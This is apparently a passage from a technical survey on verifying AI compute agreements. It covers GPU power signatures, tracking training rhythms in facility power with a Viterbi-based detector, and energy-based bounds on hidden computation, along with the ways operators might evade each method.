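Arms-control inspectors face a similar problem. They need to know whether an object handed over for dismantling is a real nuclear warhead, but its owner can't let them see the design. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe two solutions. Inspectors can check attributes that a warhead should have, such as more than an agreed mass of plutonium, or they can record the radiation from a reference warhead as a template and compare later items with it. The classifiers that look for training resemble attribute checks, while the signature check resembles template comparison. Yan and Glaser report that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat and best suited to large numbers of items of the same type. The second point fits Scher and Thiergart's expectation that most chips will run a few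 common workloads.

Templates have the same weak point as signatures. Yan and Glaser consider the most fundamental challenge to be establishing that the reference warhead is real. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that the value of every later measurement depends on doing so, and treats the problem as open.

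*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes taking a random warhead from a deployed missile during a surprise visit. A country that relies on nuclear deterrence has a strong reason to keep real warheads on its missiles. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes how inspectors and the owner then move the weapon under joint custody.

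Joint custody has a counterpart for chips, because inspectors can supervise a recording from start to finish, but the surprise visit does not. A deployed missile probably carries a real warhead, whereas a GPU in normal service may well be running the hidden training that the verifier is looking for. A surprise recording would then include that training in the reference, so the verifier has to control what the chip runs during the recording.

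### How to record a reference

The inspectors should begin with a list of everything the operator intends to run, including idling, and record each item for both the data used for the fit and the data used to set the threshold. They need enough access to confirm that nothing else is running during the recordings. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how much access that would take. Kimpson's results suggest that occasional checks would not be enough, since a minute and a half of training can spoil a recording.

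The recordings should also cover several days. In a small side experiment, Kimpson fitted a reference to ten windows from about four minutes of one decode run. That reference flagged 29 percent of decode from other days, even though the model, GPU and probe were the same. It also flagged 11 percent of the rest of its own run, so the short recording explains only part of the problem. The full reference, which included decode from three days, flagged only 5 of 850 windows across all five decode runs, each at the very start of a run.

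This drift also makes Baker and colleagues' variant look harder to carry out. If a signature changes noticeably from day to day on one GPU, it could differ even more between the verifier's GPU and the operator's, though nobody has measured that difference.

Before using the monitor, the verifier should test it on declared recordings that were left out of the reference. If the reference lacks a workload, this test will usually cause alarms. Scoring each workload in the threshold set separately also makes sense, although Kimpson didn't test this. In the silent failure, idling scored far above decode, and the verifier could have noticed the gap before idling raised the threshold. The verifier might also run the recordings through a classifier fitted elsewhere to look for hidden training, but it may reject honest work.

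As the last step, inspectors would have to run the positive controls on the monitored GPU, and repeat them whenever they change the reference. They would therefore need temporary access again from time to time, even if the operator never introduced a new workload.

### Classifiers on the same recordings

Kimpson also fitted a classifier of Gargiulo and Kulp's design to the new recordings, leaving out each disguise in turn. It did almost as well as the signature check, catching all 188 episodes and every window of co-located training. It was clearly weaker only against irregular timing, where it detected 76 percent of one run. It raised three false alarms in the 0.475 hours of decode and the signature check raised none, but that difference could easily be chance.

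The classifier had unusually good conditions, because its examples came from the monitored GPU and included the declared work. Another version, which Kimpson fitted to 300 separate recordings from the same GPU and probe, detected only 0.6 percent of the unthrottled run and labelled all prefill as training. The two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published each had one of these faults. Much of the signature check's advantage may come from knowing the declared work, although the recordings differ in other ways too. A classifier can have the same advantage if the verifier gets the same access.

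The two methods also responded differently to undeclared non-AI programs. While the GPU ran them, the signature check was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time and the classifier never was. Under a treaty that requires operators to declare everything, the alarm is correct, although inspectors would still have to find out what caused it. A cloud provider whose customers may run any program has no complete list of permitted work, so a classifier suits it better.

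### What one GPU can't settle

Kimpson's model is about one twenty-fourth the size of the smallest that Gargiulo and Kulp used, and it ran on a single GPU. A commercial service runs many models on many chips under changing load, and the reference would have to cover all of that. Kimpson didn't test how the number of recordings needed or the detector's errors would grow with a longer declaration. Training could also be more likely to resemble something in a more varied reference. Prefill is especially poorly tested, because the only recording of it was used in the fit. The detector flagged just 1 of that recording's 170 windows, but nobody knows how it would treat prefill from another day.

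The equipment adds some uncertainty. The probe did not measure the current that the GPU draws through its slot in the computer. The recorder also had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to capture, which show up in the data as false lower frequencies. In the idle recordings, where the current barely varies, these false frequencies could be up to 13 times as strong as the real signal. The idle recordings helped set the threshold, so a different recorder might have led to a different threshold.

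The most important omission is a test against an operator who adapts to the detector. None of the five disguises was designed to evade it, and Kimpson did not test diluted LoRA, the hardest disguise to catch in both earlier studies. An operator who knew the reference could adjust its training until the score fell below the threshold, as Rahman and Tajdari did with their own classifier. The operator would have to match a much narrower pattern, but in the unthrottled run its score would be only 0.03 above the threshold before any adjustment.

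## Finding a training run in the power drawn by a whole facility

An operator may refuse to let inspectors probe every GPU but accept a meter on the building's power supply. That meter measures the combined power of thousands of chips, so most of the signals the other detectors rely on disappear in the total, but a rhythm in power draw that all the chips share remains.

### Why training makes a building's power pulse

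In a large training run, all the GPUs pause together to exchange gradients, and they draw far less power while they do. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a rack power supply to absorb such changes, reports an 80 percent drop within milliseconds for an H100. These pauses repeat at the run's iteration cadence, often about once a second.

When the power draw of many GPUs rises and falls together, the changes add up, whereas independent changes mostly cancel. Suppose the power of each of 10,000 GPUs varies by 300 watts. If they vary together, the total varies by 3 megawatts. If they vary independently, the total typically varies by only 30 kilowatts, because independent variation grows with the square root of the number of GPUs. A shared rhythm therefore stands out more in a larger facility. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that a single job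 on 100,000 H100s would make the site's power swing by 66.7 megawatts.

Measurements confirm the pattern. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports power readings from a production run on H100 servers. Power varied mostly at 0.2 to 3 Hz, or in cycles of a third of a second to five seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with 83,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 GPUs. The power peaks of different racks there are only milliseconds apart, too little to blur a one-second cycle, and the swings add up across the site when one job uses most of the GPUs.

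The rhythm also reaches the public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that a year of grid measurements by the utility Dominion contained a cycle near 0.40 Hz. The cycle came from the data centres' workload, though observers first mistook it for a grid stability problem.

During inference, the chips do not all pause at the same moment. Requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths, and the serving software adds and removes requests at every decode step. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training. However, Wang and colleagues recorded a regular rhythm in inference with a fixed number of requests in progress. In a public chatbot service, such rhythms from different servers should mostly cancel out, but they might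 not in a large batch job that gives every server the same work at the same time.

### Why the rhythm wanders

A training run's cadence varies, so a verifier can't simply look for a sharp peak at one frequency. Each step lasts as long as the slowest GPU needs, so one faulty part can slow the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite production measurements in which overheating GPUs, busy host processors and congested links cut a job's speed by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift the speed by another 1 to 2 percent. A run may therefore pulse at 0.9 Hz for a few minutes and at 0.8 Hz later. In the spectrum of a long recording, its peak spreads over many frequencies and may no longer stand out from the noise.

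### Following a rhythm as it moves

In this separate study, Kimpson, Baker and Graham borrowed a solution from passive sonar, which detects the changing hum of a ship's engine, and from searches for gravitational waves. Their detector cuts a five-minute recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half, and computes each frame's spectrum, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies that are 1/16 Hz apart, so the range from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz contains 23 narrow bands, or bins.

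The detector then calculates each bin's contrast, which is the natural logarithm of the bin's strength divided by the median strength of the bins in the same frame. A contrast of 0 means the bin's strength equals the median, and 2.3 means it is about ten times the median. Comparing bins only within a frame prevents a general rise in activity from looking like a rhythm.

Finally, the detector looks for a path through the frames, with one bin in each, that collects a lot of contrast without jumping around. A path through n frames scores

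V = (1/n) × [(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ₋₁)],

where each L is the contrast of the chosen bin in one frame and each d is the number of bins the path moves before the next frame. The recording's score is that of its best path. This invented example has four frames and three bins:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 Hz | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
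| 0.94 Hz | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.88 Hz | 2.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The training run speeds up from 0.88 to 1.00 Hz. A path that follows it totals 2.3 + 2.1 + 2.4 + 2.2 = 9.0, minus a penalty of 2 for its two moves, for a score of 7.0 / 4 = 1.75. A path that stays at 1.00 Hz has no penalty but scores only 5.0 / 4 = 1.25. Noise also produces a strong bin in every frame, but usually a different one each time. If the strongest bin in the next frame is ten bins away, the penalty for moving there is 10, far more than the path could gain.

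With 23 bins and 36 frames, there are about 10^49 possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm, which gives the tracker its name, finds the best one without trying them all. It goes through the frames in order and keeps only the best path ending in each bin.

### Results on simulated power

Kimpson and colleagues had no power recordings from a real facility because operators keep them secret. A single GPU is a poor substitute because it never has to wait for other chips. On one A100, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4 percent.

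Kimpson and colleagues therefore simulated the power with a model from Ko and Zhu (2025), *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Ko and Zhu used published measurements to choose a cadence of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, a compute phase that fills 55 to 80 percent of each step, and a 30 percent drop in power during the exchange. That drop is much smaller than the 80 percent in *EasyRider*, so the model probably doesn't exaggerate the depth of the swings. Kimpson and colleagues added the slow wandering of the cadence.

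The inference model is less certain. Ko and Zhu don't provide one, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own by combining random noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz with short pulses for prefill. They chose the strengths of both themselves and haven't compared the result with measured traces. They deliberately made inference noisy, with more power in the search range than training has. They also treated the whole service as one server, although the fluctuations of many independent servers would partly cancel. Real inference could therefore be easier to tell from training than simulated inference is, unless it has regular cycles that the model leaves out.

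In each simulated facility, one dominant workload took 90 percent of the power used for AI, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector classified the dominant workload as training or inference. With the threshold set for a 1 percent false alarm rate, it detected every training run when the cadence varied by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96 percent at 1.5 Hz, the largest variation tested.

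Tests for a fixed frequency did much worse. One, which looks for the highest peak in the spectrum, detected 98 percent of runs when the centre frequency was stable, 59 percent when the cadence wandered by 0.1 Hz, and 23 percent when it wandered by 0.4 Hz. Another, which requires the cycles to stay exactly regular for the whole five minutes, never detected more than 3 percent.

Kimpson and colleagues provide the false-alarm rate that Ansari could not find in earlier work on power monitoring, but only for their simulated inference. They set the threshold so that 2 of 200 inference traces triggered false alarms, and with so few traces, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.6 percent. A real facility would need its own threshold, based on recordings that the verifier knows to be free of large training runs.

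### What the meter has to record

The tracker worked well only when the meter took at least two readings a second and each reading averaged the power over no more than half a second. Many meters average over a full second, which nearly erases a pattern that repeats every second. Each reading then covers one full cycle of high and low power, so the average is the same wherever the window starts.

At other frequencies some of the rhythm survives. Averaging over τ seconds reduces a swing of frequency f to

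|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

of its original size. With a one-second average, a 30-megawatt swing at 0.9 Hz looks like one of about 3.3 megawatts. Detection fell to 32 percent, even with 20 readings a second. A half-second average preserves 64 percent of a 1 Hz swing, and detection was 94 percent.

Taking readings too rarely has a similar effect. A meter that takes one reading a second measures a 1 Hz rhythm at the same point in every cycle, so the power seems constant. The detection rate was 33 percent at one reading a second and close to 100 percent at two. At two readings a second, rhythms above 1 Hz appear as false lower frequencies, which the tracker can still follow. Many meters filter these out, and a meter that does would need about 3.4 readings a second.

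Existing meters are often too slow. The rack power supplies in Meta's data centre average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system records a value only every few seconds. Grid operators have faster instruments, phasor measurement units, which Cheerla says report 30 or 60 times a second. One of these at the facility's connection to the grid would be fast enough. Ordinary power equipment shouldn't blur the signal much before it gets there, since according to Cheerla the power supplies still let a facility's demand change in about 50 milliseconds.

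Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, tried using only the one-second readings that utilities already collect. Their method checks whether power at several substations changes together, as it would if one training job ran at several sites. In a simulated grid with three data centres, it flagged 52 percent of the synchronised periods and 20.8 percent of the others. They designed it to warn grid operators of large simultaneous swings in power and didn't test whether it could tell training from inference. The result still suggests that slow readings from several places can't replace one fast meter.

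The tracker is also limited by its frequency range, which starts at 0.3 Hz, or one step every 3.3 seconds. Choukse and colleagues report that power swings in large jobs can repeat as slowly as once every tens of seconds. A verifier could search lower frequencies with longer frames. A frame for 20-second steps would have to last about a minute and a half to contain as many cycles as a 16-second frame does at 0.3 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues argue that slowing the cadence on purpose wastes computation, because it means processing more data per weight update than is useful. But a run that already takes such long steps for ordinary reasons would evade this version of the tracker without wasting any extra computation.

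### Disguising the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed that the operator knows the detector, its threshold and the meter, and simulated eight ways to disguise the run, at various strengths. Four disturb the timing by adding random pauses, making the cadence drift, shifting the boundaries between steps, or varying the amount of work in each step. The other four move the cadence towards the edge of the search range, soften the changes in power, fill the low phases with other work, or reduce the run's share of the facility's power.

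The tracker detected at least 95 percent of runs in 43 of the 46 combinations of disguise and strength. Random pauses hid at most 24 percent of runs and made training take more than twice as long. Only extreme variation in the amount of work hid most runs.

The test that reduced the main run's share of the power was easier than it sounds, because the simulation gave that power to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have rhythms of their own. A real operator would more likely hide a small run within a large inference service. In the closest test to this, the run took half the power and unrelated work took the rest, and several related detectors caught the run every time. Nobody has tested a run that takes, say, a tenth of the power while inference takes the rest.

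#### What irregular steps cost

An operator varies the work by changing how many small batches the GPUs process before they exchange gradients and update the weights. In the simulation, an undisguised run always processed eight. In one version of the disguise, the GPUs processed 64 or more in about one step in ten, which raised the average to 25, and the training went undetected in 55 percent of five-minute recordings. In the other version, the number varied widely but still averaged eight, and the training went undetected in 73 percent of recordings. Neither version leaves the GPUs idle, so they process as much data per second as before.

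However, they learn less from it. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the weights should change, but with diminishing returns. In the standard model that Kimpson and colleagues use, an update based on B small batches makes a fraction

B / (B + N)

of the progress that a perfect estimate would allow, where N describes how much the gradients differ from batch to batch. They measured N at about 14. An update based on 8 small batches then makes 36 percent of the possible progress, and one based on 64 makes 82 percent. The larger update uses eight times as much data for little more than twice the progress.

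They also measured the extra computation directly by training a language model with 30 million weights. The version with occasional very long steps needed 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. The version with the usual average needed 93 percent more, or 81 percent after they retuned the training settings for it. These figures come from a tiny model and could be lower in other runs. According to the formula, an operator whose batches are small compared with N can make them uneven with little extra computation.

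### Adding up evidence over a day

False alarms add up over a long period of monitoring, as they do with the classifiers for single GPUs. A day contains 288 five-minute windows. If 1 percent of the windows at an honest facility trigger an alarm at random, the facility has a 94 percent chance of at least one alarm a day.

Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by keeping a running total of the evidence. The total starts at 1, and after every window the verifier multiplies it by a factor based on how the window's score compares with 5,000 scores from permitted work. The factor is 1/(2√p), where p is the share of all the scores, counting the new one, that are at least as high as the new one. A score at the top 1 percent mark multiplies the total by 5, a middling score by 0.71, and the lowest by 0.5. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds 1,000, as it would after five windows in a row at the 1 percent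 mark.

For honest work, every value of p is equally likely, and the factor averages 1. The total then behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. A gambler who starts with one pound has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 pounds. Three false alarms occurred in 2,000 simulated days of honest work.

The test caught most of the disguised runs within hours:

| | Occasional very long steps | Variable steps with the usual average |
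|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Extra computation for the same result | 267% | 93% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |

Watching for longer would barely improve the 87 percent detection rate. Of the 200 simulated runs, 26 went undetected all day, and for 25 of those the total doesn't tend to grow. The hardest runs to detect had a cadence between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz, which an operator could choose deliberately. If the 200 runs were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz and all 26 undetected runs were between 0.9 and 1.3 Hz, roughly a third of the runs in that narrower range went undetected.

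The verifier could also improve the detector by adding up the evidence from all possible paths instead of using only the best one. When Kimpson and colleagues tried this, detection in single windows rose from 28 to 36 percent for the harder disguise. They didn't repeat the day-long test with this version.

The protection against false alarms assumes that an honest facility's windows are independent. A cooling system or a customer's program that produced a rhythm for weeks would raise the total in every window and soon trigger a false alarm.

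### Power smoothing and storage

Operators already have a reason to remove the rhythm, because large, regular swings in power can damage generators and destabilise the grid. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, a US utility, limits a connected facility's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 Hz. A run on 100,000 H100s would exceed this limit by a factor of about 2.5, according to estimates in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*.

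Meeting such a limit wouldn't necessarily hide the run. In the simulations, power equipment that removed half of the rhythm barely affected the tracker's performance. When the equipment removed 90 to 100 percent of the rhythm near the middle of the search range, the detection rate fell to between 45 and 63 percent.

Some operators go further and have the GPUs run meaningless calculations whenever training pauses. Ardestani and colleagues report that this completely removed the training pulses from a very large cluster's power draw and slowed training by less than 3 percent. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software that reacts within about five milliseconds. NVIDIA's GB200 has a related built-in function that keeps the chip's power above a chosen minimum. When Choukse and colleagues simulated this function on their production recording, it increased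 energy use by 10.5 percent.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simulations, where filling the low phases never hid a run. The reason may be that each simulated step has a slightly different power level, so some variation remains even after the operator fills every dip. Nobody has run the tracker on power levelled by real smoothing software. If the tracker fails on it, smoothing is a far cheaper disguise than irregular steps, and the operator has an innocent reason to use it. Moving the meter closer to the chips wouldn't help, because the filler work runs on the GPUs.

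Energy storage is an alternative that wastes less power. A battery or bank of capacitors charges while the GPUs wait and discharges while they compute, so the building draws a steady load. If 100,000 H100s compute for 0.8 seconds and then wait for 0.2, levelling the 66.7-megawatt swing takes only about 3 kilowatt-hours of storage, a small fraction of an electric car's battery. But the equipment has to charge at about 53 megawatts and switch between charging and discharging every second, which makes it expensive and wears it out.

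Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate energy storage that flattens the load completely, and they accept that it would erase the signal at the building's meter. The verifier could instead meter the power between the storage and the GPUs, or meter the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training run. If the storage is inside each rack, as in *EasyRider*, the verifier would need access to every rack and would lose the main advantage of metering the building.

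### Training without a shared rhythm

In asynchronous training, groups of GPUs update the model without waiting for one another. If each group keeps its own pace, the swings in their power draw partly cancel, as they do in inference. Kimpson and colleagues designed the tracker for synchronised training and don't establish whether it works in this case. As an approximation, they simulated a run with a strongly drifting and slipping cadence, and three related detectors caught between 47 and 100 percent of it. But that run had one rhythm for the whole facility, so it doesn't show how well the detectors would work if each group had its own.

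Asynchronous methods can make the model less accurate or slower to learn, so most large runs are still synchronised. But Choukse and colleagues urge developers to explore these methods to reduce power swings. If the methods improve, operators may adopt them to help the grid, and the tracker would lose its signal even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

### Rhythms that aren't training

The tracker detects a regular schedule, which work other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads, including inference requests sent in regular bursts, a repeating program unrelated to AI, and a power controller that switches up and down. They tested three classifiers on these loads. Two used the tracker's score along with other features, and the third used the shape of the power trace. All three mislabelled at least 97 percent of the traces from each load as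 training.

One of the loads performed complete training steps but discarded every weight update. Its power trace is the same as that of real training, so no analysis of the power could distinguish the two. An operator has little reason to run such a decoy, but a compliant operator might well run inference with a regular power cycle. Servers that do only prefill, or that work through a large batch of test questions, could produce a cycle similar to that of training.

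The hardware itself also causes periodic changes in power draw. The A100's power management produced an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz, within the tracker's range. Oscillations from separate cards should mostly cancel out, so this matters less in a large facility. Dominion also recorded a data-centre oscillation near 14.7 Hz, well outside the tracker's range, and the owner traced it to the backup power units.

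Gravitational-wave researchers keep a list of the frequencies their own instruments produce, and they discard signals that match it. A verifier could make such a list for each facility but would need access to the equipment, and an operator who knew the list could move the training cadence to one of the ignored frequencies. If an agreement allows fine-tuning or small training runs, their rhythms can also set off the tracker, so the verifier would still have to find out how large a run is.

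## Bounding how much computation a power reading could hide

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that an agreement can set its threshold as a total number of operations or as a processing speed. To enforce either kind of threshold, a verifier has to estimate that total or speed, not just recognise that a facility is training a model.

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier that has metered a machine's electricity could try to estimate how much more the machine could have computed than its operator declared. In 2025, Baker and colleagues saw no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from physical measurements. They expected that a verifier might get only several possible answers, such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was running inference.

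In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate how large the uncertainty is. They use only the total energy over a period, not how the power varied during it. They also count the operations the chip carries out, which can exceed the number the algorithm needs. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, the chips in a training run declared at 10^25 operations perform 1.5 × 10^25 because the software recomputes intermediate results to save memory.

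### Why energy doesn't fix the number of operations

A chip's power draw is roughly

P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one uses, and P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip draws even without computing. If r and P₀ were constant, the verifier could subtract the overhead and divide by r. But r depends on how the chip does the work.

Most of an operation's energy goes into switching circuits between 0 and 1. This energy depends on how many circuits the operation involves, what share of them switch, and the square of the supply voltage. To measure how much r can vary, Kimpson, Baker and Graham had an A100 multiply matrices in 60 combinations of five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data.

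| What the operator can change | Effect on the energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating point | 13.5-fold |
| Data values, from all zeros to the most expensive patterns | 1.88-fold |
| Memory location, from the chip's cache to its main memory | 1.04-fold |
| Voltage | About 1.5-fold (estimated, not measured) |

Energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation across the combinations, a factor of about 25. Number format matters most because numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits.

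Data values affect power use because a circuit uses most of its energy when a bit changes. Multiplying zeros changes very few bits. Power use was highest when the data alternated between two patterns, 0101… and 1010…, so every bit of the input flipped each time. Other researchers have found similar effects. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a test in which an A100 drew 67 percent more power when it multiplied random numbers than when it multiplied fixed ones, with matrices of the same size. It also cites *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (Gregersen, Patel and Choukse), which found changes of nearly 40 percent.

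Memory location made little difference in this test because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. It would probably matter more in work that does less arithmetic per byte. The voltage figure is an estimate because the cluster didn't allow the researchers to set the clock speed, which largely determines the voltage. They assumed voltage can vary by about 10 percent in either direction, which gives a factor of (1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5.

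The uncertainty is much smaller when nobody is cheating. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) predicts the energy a B200 uses for the large matrix multiplications typical of AI. Assuming a fixed energy per operation gave an average error of 5.9 percent and a worst error of 25 percent. A detailed model of voltage and data movement reduced the average error to 0.69 percent. But that model relies on event counts from inside the chip and needs separate calibration for each card and each kind of data. An operator could falsify the counts or change the data, so a verifier with only a power meter can't get this accuracy.

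### Two limits on hidden work

The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the verifier has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran in its declared number format, though hidden work may use any format.

Two things limit the hidden work: the energy it can use without raising suspicion, and the time left on the chip.

#### The energy limit

Suppose the operator declares C operations. Depending on the data and other details, honest work could cost anything from r_low to r_high per operation. The verifier therefore has to accept any total up to C × r_high plus the highest plausible overhead. A cheating operator does the declared work at r_low, keeps the overhead as low as possible, and spends the difference on hidden operations that cost r_hidden each:

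hidden operations = [(r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE₀] / r_hidden.

Here ΔE₀ is the uncertainty about the overhead energy. To compare machines and periods of different sizes, divide by the machine's capacity, the number of operations it could perform in the period at the peak rate for the declared format. If the declared work takes up a share h of that capacity, the energy limit becomes

s × h + b,

where s = (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden, and b is the hidden work that the overhead uncertainty alone could pay for.

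#### The capacity limit

The declared work takes at least a share h of the period, so at most 1 − h is free. If the hidden format runs γ times as fast as the declared one, the free time has room for

(1 − h) × γ.

#### Where the limits cross

Hidden work has to stay within both limits, so the bound is whichever is lower. The energy limit rises with h, because more declared work provides more cover. The capacity limit falls, because more declared work leaves less free time. The operator chooses h, so the verifier has to assume the worst case, which is where the two lines cross. Setting s × h + b equal to (1 − h) × γ gives

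h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

and

β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ).

β* is the largest amount of hidden computation that the energy reading can't rule out, as a multiple of the machine's capacity. (If b is larger than γ, the lines never cross, and the worst case is simply γ.)

### The bound for an A100

In the main example, the declared work uses 16-bit floating-point numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit integers. The declared work consumed between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation.

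To measure how much energy hidden work uses, Kimpson, Baker and Graham ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second period, added increasing numbers of multiplications of zeros, and measured how much the energy rose per added operation. Each extra operation added 0.53 picojoules, and they used the lower end of the confidence range, 0.51. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a higher figure, because the total includes power the chip draws even when idle.

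The overhead ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold card to 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. Allowing 5 percent for meter error widens the gap to 41.2 watts. The A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, so γ = 2. Therefore

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14

b = 41.2 watts / (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) = 41.2 / 159 = 0.26

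h* = (2 − 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 0.42

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16.

At other levels of declared use, the limits are:

| Declared share of capacity (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At h = 0.42, the declared work averages 131 trillion operations a second and could legitimately draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts. In the worst case, the operator does it for 144 watts, which leaves 143 watts for hidden work, plus the 41 from the overhead. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, those 184 watts could power about 361 trillion hidden operations a second. The chip also has time for them, since the declared work leaves it free for 58 percent of the period and it can do 624 trillion operations a second.

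β* is measured relative to the work the GPU could do if it spent the whole period on 16-bit arithmetic at full speed. A bound of 1.16 means that the power readings can't rule out hidden work 16 percent larger than that. The chip can physically do this much because its 8-bit operations run twice as fast. If the hidden work also has to use a 16-bit format, β* falls to 0.66.

A better meter or a longer observation wouldn't lower the bound. Random measurement errors average out over time, but the energy used per operation remains uncertain, and the amount of work the operator could hide grows with the length of the observation.

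The worst case is also close to ordinary use. Large training runs typically reach around 40 percent of a chip's peak rate, so an honest developer might well declare h = 0.4. The formula then treats the other 60 percent as spare capacity, even though the chip may be busy the whole time. A verifier who knew how long the declared work should take could correct for this. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the hours that chips were active with the hours the declared work would need at an efficient rate. That rate is hard to choose because, they report, chips run at anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of their peak, depending on the work and how well programmers have optimised it. β* would be 0.91 if it were calculated from the speeds that Kimpson, Baker and Graham's programs reached instead of the published peaks.

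### A schedule that passed the test

The bound sets every uncertain quantity to the value that helps the operator most. A single real program might not be able to reach all those values at once, so the researchers also tried to build a schedule that hid as much work as possible.

The experiment compared two ten-second runs with the same number of declared multiplications. The honest run used data that took more energy to multiply, then sat idle. The cheating run used data that took less energy and filled the spare time with hidden 8-bit work until its energy use matched the honest run's. The cheating run passed if it used no more energy than the honest average plus three standard deviations.

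The largest hidden load that passed was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, at h = 0.216. The formula allows 0.72 at that level of declared use. The experiment fell short partly because the high-energy data used only 1.84 picojoules per operation, not 2.19. The programs also ran below the published peak speeds, so above about h = 0.24 the work no longer fitted into ten seconds. For this GPU and these assumptions, the true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

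Hiding useful work would be harder. The hidden operations in this test used 0.54 picojoules each, about the same as multiplying zeros. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran a layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, in 8-bit form on real text, which used at least 2.5 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the same spare energy would have been enough for only about 0.09 of a machine's computation. A company serving real customers also can't freely replace their data with data that takes less energy to process, though a verifier with only a power meter wouldn't know which data the company used.

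### Re-running the declared work

The verifier can rerun the declared work on its own hardware, using the same data as the operator, and measure the energy per operation directly. This narrows the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules to the difference between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. Rerunning the work would also show how many operations the chip repeats to save memory.

Energy use differed by no more than 2 to 3 percent across four A100s. Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume a slightly larger difference of 0.05 picojoules, which lowers β* to 0.34. They haven't measured how much energy use would differ between chip generations or cooling systems. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, β* would be about 0.54.

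Two further assumptions lower the bound. If hidden work uses at least as much energy as the Pythia layer, the bound falls to 0.071. If the GPU is also in use throughout the period, its overhead must be higher than a cold card's, and the bound falls to 0.059.

| What the verifier knows or assumes (each row adds to those above) | β* | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared 16-bit format | 1.16 | A separate way to confirm the declaration |
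| The declared work's cost per operation | 0.34 | Re-running it at the operator's clock speed, which the verifier has no trusted way to learn today |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as a real language-model layer | 0.071 | An assumption based on two measured versions of one layer |
| The GPU is in use throughout the period | 0.059 | An assumption about the GPU's state |

The main obstacle is not knowing the clock speed of the operator's chip. If it ran at a different speed from the chip used for the re-run, its voltage was probably different too, and the measured energy use could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Without the clock speed, re-running the work lowers the bound only to about 1, which is hardly better than the bound from checking the number format.

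The chip could report its clock speed in a signed message, the facility could lock the speed by policy, or an antenna could measure it from the chip's emissions. None of these methods is ready for use. The verifier would also have to know where the operator's chip kept its data in memory, though the location mattered little in the A100 tests.

The two lowest values depend on assumptions about the operator, who could deliberately violate them. Hidden work could require less computation than the Pythia layer and still be useful. The measurements also don't cover every way to design or compress a model.

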